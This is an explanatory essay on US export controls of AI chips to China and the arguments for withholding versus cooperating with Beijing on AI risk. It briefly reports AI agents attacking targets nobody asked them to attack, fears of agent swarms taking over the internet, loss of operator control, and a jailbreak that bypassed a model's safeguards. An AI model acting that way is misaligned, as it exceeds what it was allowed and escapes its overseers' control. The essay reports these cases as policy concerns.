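# Withholding Advanced AI from China and Cooperating with Beijing on Catastrophic Risk

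## The two policies and the rules behind them

The United States follows two policies towards China on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It keeps the best AI chips, the machines that make them and the computing power they supply away from Chinese companies, and it holds talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, released a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary,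 Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two men had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Withholding, or technology denial, means keeping advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment, computing services or models from Chinese firms and the Chinese state. Its main tool is the export control, which requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to listed destinations or users. Engagement means talks, exchanges or agreements with Beijing that aim to reduce the dangers of AI. A recent example is the direct line for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents, covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Engagement can be much more limited than international regulation, which Trump rejected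 in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Most of the controls restrict access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Ideas and data cross borders easily, but the specialised chips that supply compute are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, so a government can count them and stop some at a port. The usual measure of what withholding achieves is the lead, the number of months by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the lead is seven months, the best Chinese model today is about as good as the best US model was seven months ago.

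Supporters of both policies cite catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a national or global scale. This includes three dangers that are useful to distinguish.

- State misuse: a government uses AI for repression at home or war abroad. Withholding answers this danger directly, because it takes capability away from the government in question.
- Private misuse: criminals or terrorists use AI to design a pathogen or to cripple a power grid. The nationality of the model matters little to the victims, and both governments have reason to want it stopped.
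- Loss of control: AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. An American laboratory could cause this as readily as a Chinese one, so slowing China removes one possible source and leaves the other.

People often treat these dangers as one, as in the argument "AI could be catastrophic, therefore China must not have it". That conclusion follows fairly naturally from the danger of state misuse, but drawing it from loss of control requires extra premises, such as that the leading country would use its lead to improve safety. The two governments also tend to talk about different dangers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, justifies the restriction by citing better weapons (nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional), cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms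 and disinformation, which are mostly things a rival state might do. Xi's phrase about human control is closer to the third danger. The understanding on military decisions relates to both.

The policies may undermine each other. Withholding is meant to slow China down, but an agreement on AI needs China's consent, and Beijing may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, if it concludes that Washington wants limits only to stay ahead. Seeking cooperation can also weaken withholding, because a president who wants a good summit may loosen the controls to get one. Neither outcome is inevitable. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, Global Times reported, but Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety three days after its release.

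### Chips and chipmaking equipment, 2022 to 2024

The present system began on 7 October 2022. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule covering advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items, according to the summary of its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Before then, Washington had mostly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, but the new rule applied to a class of product and to China as a whole.

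A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, met both thresholds. The rule also covered equipment, to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to ship tools to Chinese factories producing logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres or finer, and US citizens and residents needed one to support that production. From the start, BIS justified the controls as a response to state misuse, citing military uses of AI and supercomputing and human rights abuses.

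The test for data exchange was a weak point. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with slower links and the same processing power, which it could sell to China without a licence. It later released the H800, a similarly modified version of the much faster H100. Slower links hold back a large cluster, where thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, but engineers can work around much of the lost speed.

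The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route a year later. It dropped the test for data exchange, so processing power alone could trigger the licence requirement. It also added a test of performance density (processing power divided by chip area), because a buyer could otherwise assemble a powerful system from many small chips that each stayed under the limit. A companion rule revised the controls on chipmaking equipment.

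The October 2023 revision also required exporters to get licences to send chips to many countries besides China, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever it operated. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries under the licence requirement just before the November 2026 rule. The revision did not settle whether a Chinese company could rent a chip that it could not buy, and that question stayed open for three years.

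The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to items made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or tools, as the makers of nearly every advanced chip do. Washington can therefore regulate a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a data centre in Malaysia. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) applied the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, because a processor without it is idle much of the time.

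### How the rules measure a chip

The score for processing power is total processing performance, or TPP. Almost every later rule depends on it, including the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and training and running a neural network consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count one multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip works on. If a chip handles several sizes, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

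The main data-centre version of the H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which gives 1,979 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by 8, the bit length, gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit of 4,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is about the same, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format.

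Nvidia also advertises a figure of 3,958 trillion operations for the same chip, which can mislead because it relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero. TPP counts only the ordinary ("dense") speed.

TPP doesn't measure memory. A chip can therefore score low on TPP and still be good at running a finished model for users, where memory speed is often the bottleneck.

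### The H20, the H200 and a change of purpose

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 revision. The chip peaks at about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That TPP and its low performance density kept it just outside the list. Its memory is faster than the standard H100's.

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government now required a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly, which it can do within days, and left the published thresholds unchanged. Three months later the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and officials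 argued that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips than to leave the market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI processors. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. The company had lobbied for the reversal and stood to earn billions from it, so its claim that the sales served the national interest deserves scrutiny, though it could still be right.

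Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS put the policy into law in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for China or Macau, but for certain chips they would now judge each application on its merits. The change applied only to chips with a TPP below 21,000, which included the H200 but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

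Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, sales of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of the volume shipped for use in the United States. Production for China could not take factory capacity away from American customers, and buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The aim in 2022 had been to keep China below a fixed level of capability, but by early 2026 the policy was closer to rationing. China could have powerful chips in limited numbers, so long as American buyers came first.

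However, legal permission did not create much of a market. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, described Nvidia in November as having lost access to China's domestic chip market. Rediff reported that Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### Models: a short-lived rule and an 18-day order

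For most of this period, the US restricted exports of AI hardware but not of the models themselves. The Biden administration tried to change that in its last days. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. It also restricted exports of model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The reasoning was that chip controls achieve little if a rival can obtain the finished model.

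Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS said it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. Industry had protested, as had allied governments that disliked their place in the tiers. BIS kept the older chip controls. It also warned that supplying computing services to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use. Suppliers are expected to check such customers more closely after a warning of this kind, but not every such sale is forbidden.

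The government first restricted particular models in June 2026, in response to a reported security flaw rather than to China. According to the opinion article *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to Bessent. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

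The order treated a Canadian customer like a Chinese one, and Anthropic had in any case already closed its services to Chinese-controlled companies, so as a measure of withholding from China it added little. It matters more as a precedent. Commerce relied on its power over "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Whether typing a question into a model on an American server falls under this is unsettled. The software never leaves the country, as Rasser notes from an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, and an Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. (Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Rasser, who disclaims any wish to promote the company's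 positions, also found the process opaque.)

No standing control on model weights replaced the order. The November 2026 rule deleted the category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The June 2026 letter is therefore the closest thing to a precedent for future action.

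### The rule of 16 November 2026

Remote access means renting controlled chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. A Chinese developer sends its program and data over the internet to chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which run the program and send back the results. After October 2023, demand for AI chips fell in China and rose in the countries around it, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027; Singh takes the figures from Nikkei Asia.

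Politics supplied the timing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had come under scrutiny over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal linked to the company days before BIS acted. Megaspeed says that it follows the law, Outlook India reported. In the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation, and the law firm WilmerHale, in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes it as a sign of disagreement inside the government. ("Super intelligence" is simply the term that US agencies now use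 for AI, following an executive order.)

The central provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain data centres, wherever in the world they are. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries. These countries, listed as group D:5 in the export regulations, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case.

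The number becomes concrete with the TPP of a single H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

So a data centre may rent restricted customers up to 757 H100s running at full strength. TechCrunch rounded this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats. The limit is the same for both chips because they share a processor. For the newer B200, whose TPP is about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips, and it will shrink further with each generation unless BIS raises the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. A tenant below the limit can still run models for many users or train a modest one, but would struggle to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

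Only the share of a data centre that serves restricted companies counts toward the threshold. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the count covers "linked data centres", meaning sites that a network joins into a single pool. The threshold seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but if the company then joined the sites together for one large training run, they might count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how sites are counted together.

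Much of the rule concerns what suppliers and data centres must know about customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that a supplier must be able to show how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm counts as serving the Chinese firm. The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for European clients must get a licence when it later takes on a large Chinese one.

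A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion (the onward sale or smuggling of chips to forbidden users). Advanced chips sent to these countries now need a licence even when no Chinese customer is involved, with an exception for American companies. Commerce can add other countries, and BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination with a new requirement, though BIS's summary names only the five.

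The rule contains several exemptions:

- Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence. They have to meet monthly reporting requirements, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.
- Data centres need no licence under the remote-access provision for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users of shops and social media. The chips must do nothing else for that customer, and someone must file a report. BIS's reason is that such systems do not pose the same threat.
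- Shipments already on their way on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December 2026, a date given in Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

The rule also tightens a check on chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the check in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), after processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei hardware. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise or the designer has a trusted status. The new rule removes some of the ways a factory can show this. It is aimed at Chinese designers that order through third countries, but it affects others too. Designers in Israel cannot qualify for one of the trusted categories, and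 Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without prior approval.

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Counting from 19 November, the period ends on 17 February 2027. This grace period is limited, because BIS also maintains that some of this business was already illegal. The 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now interprets that phrase to include a data centre abroad where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute. BIS invites companies that interpreted the phrase differently to report themselves.

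Many did read them differently, with some justification. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes that advice and adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress had not passed the act when BIS issued the rule. A court might therefore question the authority to regulate rented compute, much as the plaintiffs in the June lawsuit question the authority to regulate access to models. The case for the rule is stronger where it restricts the sale of a chip to a data centre, which is a conventional export, than where it restricts what the data centre does with the chip afterwards.

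The rule is "interim final", so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. Law firms' guides of 1 and 2 December still describe the provisions as BIS published them. Trump has since talked of limiting data centres run abroad by American companies, which the rule exempts in the five countries, but it is unclear whether this will become policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

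## The case for withholding: authoritarian power and a democratic lead

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that set a new aim for export controls. Washington had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. For advanced chips, Sullivan said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic, and above all its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made the best-known argument for applying the same aim to AI itself. It has five steps:

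1. Advanced AI will shift military power between states, and it will let a government repress its people without large numbers of human enforcers.
2. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would use it for both purposes.
3. Of the things needed to build advanced AI, compute is the one that outsiders can most readily restrict.
4. Restricting it therefore keeps democracies in the lead.
5. A lead gives the leading companies time for safety work that a close race would not.

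The claims about power and the CCP explain why a lead would be worth having. If they are wrong, it matters much less whether the controls work.

Anthropic has a financial interest in withholding, since weaker Chinese rivals would presumably help its sales. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. A photo caption in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) shows that Amodei was at the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's expected share listing. The argument for withholding could still be right, and people with no AI models to sell also make much of it.

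### What AI would do for an authoritarian state

In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, to imagine ten million people joining a country overnight, each as able as a Nobel prizewinner in every field. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects AI to produce something like it within a few years. It would speed up science and the economy, and it could analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he raised the number to 100 million and imagined a government assigning ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A nation without such AI, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

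Another argument for withholding is that advanced AI could strengthen repression. Dictators have always needed police, informers, censors and soldiers, which limits them, because people are expensive and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest statement on China, argues that powerful AI may remove this limit. Cameras and phones already collect far more than officers can review, but a capable model could go through all of it and infer what each citizen thinks and plans. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army might also carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would resist. A government with both tools would be very hard to remove, and he thinks such repression could become permanent.

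Anthropic's evidence that the CCP would use AI like this comes mostly from what the party already does:

- In Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control the population. China has also exported such technology to other autocracies.
- The party uses AI to censor speech and, Anthropic says, to hack foreign companies and governments.
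- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is buying commercial AI. Its purchases include models from DeepSeek for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive cyber operations.

The PLA's strategists hope AI will let them catch up with the US military and then overtake it. A witness before the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) described this as part of a wider strategy to displace the American-led order, in which China would surpass the United States in technology and become able to defeat its forces.

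David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress a more vivid scenario, in which Chinese drones rise from trucks and warehouses beside American bomber bases during a crisis over Taiwan, while compromised equipment in data centres destabilises the power grid. Chinese hackers then blind US missile defences with AI trained on smuggled and rented American chips. The scenario shows why people outside the AI industry worry, but only part of it depends on chips. Hiding drones in a warehouse does not require a frontier model. Feith's attackers also use a model stolen from an American laboratory, and chip controls do not prevent such theft.

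### From chips to a lead

Foreign governments can do little about China's talented AI researchers, cheap energy and plentiful data, but they can limit its access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, said that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor under American control that could let the CCP close the gap. He had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, but he told the senators that the administration had acted too slowly.

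When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model close to the best American ones at an apparently tiny cost, many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that a cheap model was no surprise because the cost of reaching any given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year across the industry, even as companies spent more on each new generation. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. China would have such AI too if it could get millions of chips; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would.

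The case for withholding does not require export controls to stop every chip or to last forever. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never designed to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, and that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000, some of them smuggled. A million chips would mean tens of billions of dollars in trade, which is much harder to hide. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

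One objection is that scarce compute will push Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding them also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. It expects the advantage of having more compute to compound as AI models do more of the research.

Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, it could spend six months of that making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It could also extend its lead by building faster, but then it would have less time to be careful. Holding China back appealed to him because it extends the lead without reducing that time. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

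By September 2026, Amodei was calling on the industry to use some of democracies' lead over China to slow the growth of AI capabilities, so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the passage, companies in democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed more than that, Chinese projects could pass them. On this view, chip controls and slower development at home are parts of the same plan, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown.

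Amodei's requests on China have also grown. In early 2025 he wanted to ban the H20 but was less worried about rented chips, since a supplier can cut off access at once. Stan reports that by September 2026 he wanted Washington to crack down on remote access to chips as well as smuggling. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he repeated this on 30 November and also asked for tougher measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei backed three export-control bills. Mowshowitz leans towards supporting them but objects that Anthropic, by racing to build the most advanced AI, pushes others to race too.

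Withholding advanced AI from China does not rule out talking to Beijing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical of cooperation but that it was worth trying, even if treaties made things only 10 per cent safer. He thought that two hostile powers would stop only if they saw compelling evidence of a danger to every country, and he urged advocates of a pause to produce that evidence. The last step of his September plan was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though it would be difficult to check that they complied. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, described this step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

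Beall (2025) took a similar position before a House committee. He wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he thought nobody could win a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He therefore wanted Washington to be open to narrow talks and perhaps a deal, given adequate verification. Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second.

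### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic presents the choice as two imagined futures. In the first, Washington has acted against smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and tightened the controls on chipmaking tools. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to repair their cyber defences and set international rules for AI. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, the lead attracts allies and talent, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

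In the second future, Washington loosens the controls or leaves the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and PLA hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer second-best but cheap models. They can export older Chinese chips because American chips meet part of the demand at home. Chinese companies have bought those American chips under licence, smuggled them or rented them abroad.

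Anthropic is aiming for a lead roughly two to four times the present gap, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at about six to seven months. Anthropic's second future, by contrast, looks a lot like 2026 with more Chinese data centres.

Presenting only two scenarios can also make the choice look simpler than it is. Anthropic does not describe a future in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or one in which an American company leads by two years and loses control of its own model. The scenarios help explain what Anthropic hopes and fears, but they are not evidence that its policies would lead to the better outcome.

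### What counts as a lead

Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and that the CCP could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that this is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead covers, how large it is and how long it would last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals, and a model released in October can overtake September's best. He thinks the lead that matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

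Trump's version of the argument shows this weakness most clearly. He said in September that whoever wins AI wins, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026).

Anthropic is more careful, rejecting the idea of a finish line and distinguishing four kinds of competition: how capable a country's models are, how widely it uses them at home, how much of the world runs on them, and whether its politics stay stable through the upheaval. The company considers capability the most important but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

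That is a sensible concession, but it weakens the case for concentrating on the lead. In Anthropic's bad scenario, the United States does badly even though it still has the better models. So a lead of a few months must be worth little, while one of 12 to 24 months is worth a great deal. Anthropic says little about how long a lead between the two would have to be to bring much of the benefit, and a government would need to know that to decide how much to give up for a longer one.

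### From a better model to military power

Anthropic's view is strongest for cyber operations, because attack software needs no factory and a government can start using a new model in weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. If China is a year behind, defenders have about a year to repair flaws before a Chinese model of equal strength can look for them. How much this helps depends on whether power companies and hospitals install the repairs.

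Drones are a harder case because, as Bauschard points out, they require minerals, parts, trained engineers and a way to get the finished weapons to the battlefield. China is strong in much of this, with more than 30 per cent of global manufacturing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee witness. Amodei anticipated part of this objection in his DeepSeek essay. He argued that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could still come out ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and already had the industrial base. This is a good reason to fear parity, but it also suggests that an American lead in AI would partly make up for China's manufacturing advantage, which is a more modest benefit than the "commanding lead" Anthropic hopes for.

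Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology, and one that needs a year to adopt a new model gains little from being seven months ahead. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to command systems. Beall complained that the US military takes months or years over steps that should take days.

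The comparison with Marines and swordsmen is also weak. Amodei's example used a three-year gap, longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic thinks achievable. It also leaves out China's nuclear weapons.

A modest lead could become decisive if AI systems improved their successors, because the leading country would then progress faster than its rival. Amodei suggested in the DeepSeek essay that a temporary lead might become a lasting one this way. But he now regards this process, known as recursive self-improvement, as one of the main dangers. His November proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a powerful new model to improve future ones, InfoCom reports. The two positions are compatible, since a wait of that length would use up only a small part of a two-year lead. Still, American companies can rely less on self-improvement to widen the gap as they become more cautious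 about it.

Seeking a decisive lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It may well do so once it exists, but the danger would come in the years before, while China could still hope to stop the US from gaining that advantage.

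### Whether a lead would prevent repression

The evidence from Xinjiang strongly suggests that the party will use AI against a whole population when it has the means. But the authorities there relied on facial recognition and databases that don't need a frontier model, and they also hired large numbers of police. The claim that better AI would replace the police is therefore a forecast, though it seems plausible because language models are good at work like reviewing recordings and messages.

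A bigger problem is that repression does not depend on who leads in AI. In war, it matters how one side's weapons compare with the other's, but a government watching its own citizens only needs a model that is good enough for the job. Suppose a model built in 2028 can run an automated police state. In Anthropic's good scenario, China has an equally capable one in 2029 or 2030, so the controls would delay the harm to Chinese citizens by a year or two but not prevent it.

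Anthropic's argument applies better to countries outside China. If American systems are clearly superior, other countries are less likely to buy Chinese surveillance technology or depend on Chinese data centres. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and requires every member to reject AI-powered repression. Access to the technology would give countries a reason to accept these limits. The coalition could do much less for people in China, unless Beijing eventually wanted to join.

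### Whether American control is safe

Amodei does not assume that democracies as they are can be trusted with this much power. He warns that a government could use automated weapons to entrench itself, and that US agencies can already buy data about Americans from private companies for bulk analysis. He proposes to close that loophole, ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and make their use elsewhere accountable to courts and legislatures. He also doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of the technology.

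Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the worry is practical. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared it a threat to the US supply chain, under a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries, the Miami Herald reported, and a court then blocked a ban on government use of its technology. Critics can say that the American government punished a company for insisting on limits, while defenders can cite the court's ruling, because a Chinese company would have had little hope of winning such a case against the army. The comparison favours the United States, but that advantage depends on courts and laws continuing to work as AI gets more powerful, and Congress has not adopted the limits that Amodei proposes.

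Advanced AI may end up under nobody's control. Bauschard asks why the United States should still be able to command AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies. Amodei himself fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He was alarmed by an incident at OpenAI, an American company, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

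He answers that Chinese projects would run the same risks with less care. In support, Anthropic cites figures showing that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a DeepSeek model from that year complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so users can remove any safeguards.

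These are good reasons to worry about criminals and terrorists using Chinese models. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because whether a model refuses to help with a bomb does not determine whether it will deceive its operators.

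## The case for cooperation first: shared danger and the cost of a race

Others conclude from the same poorly protected Chinese models that Washington should help Beijing make them safer. They argue that a model with weak safeguards endangers Americans whichever country built it, and that racing leaves both countries less time to fix the problem. Trying to deny China the technology signals to Beijing that the United States wants to dominate it, which gives China a reason to race and to distrust American safety proposals. Yet Americans could enjoy most of AI's benefits without dominating anyone, and China has its own reasons to fear a catastrophe.

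Someone can accept all of this and still want chip controls. Jake Sullivan, for example, called for as large a lead as possible in a 2022 speech. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he still wants America to lead but thinks it would be deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the dangers. Others would replace the controls altogether, a much bigger step that needs a stronger argument than talks do.

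### Disasters that cross borders

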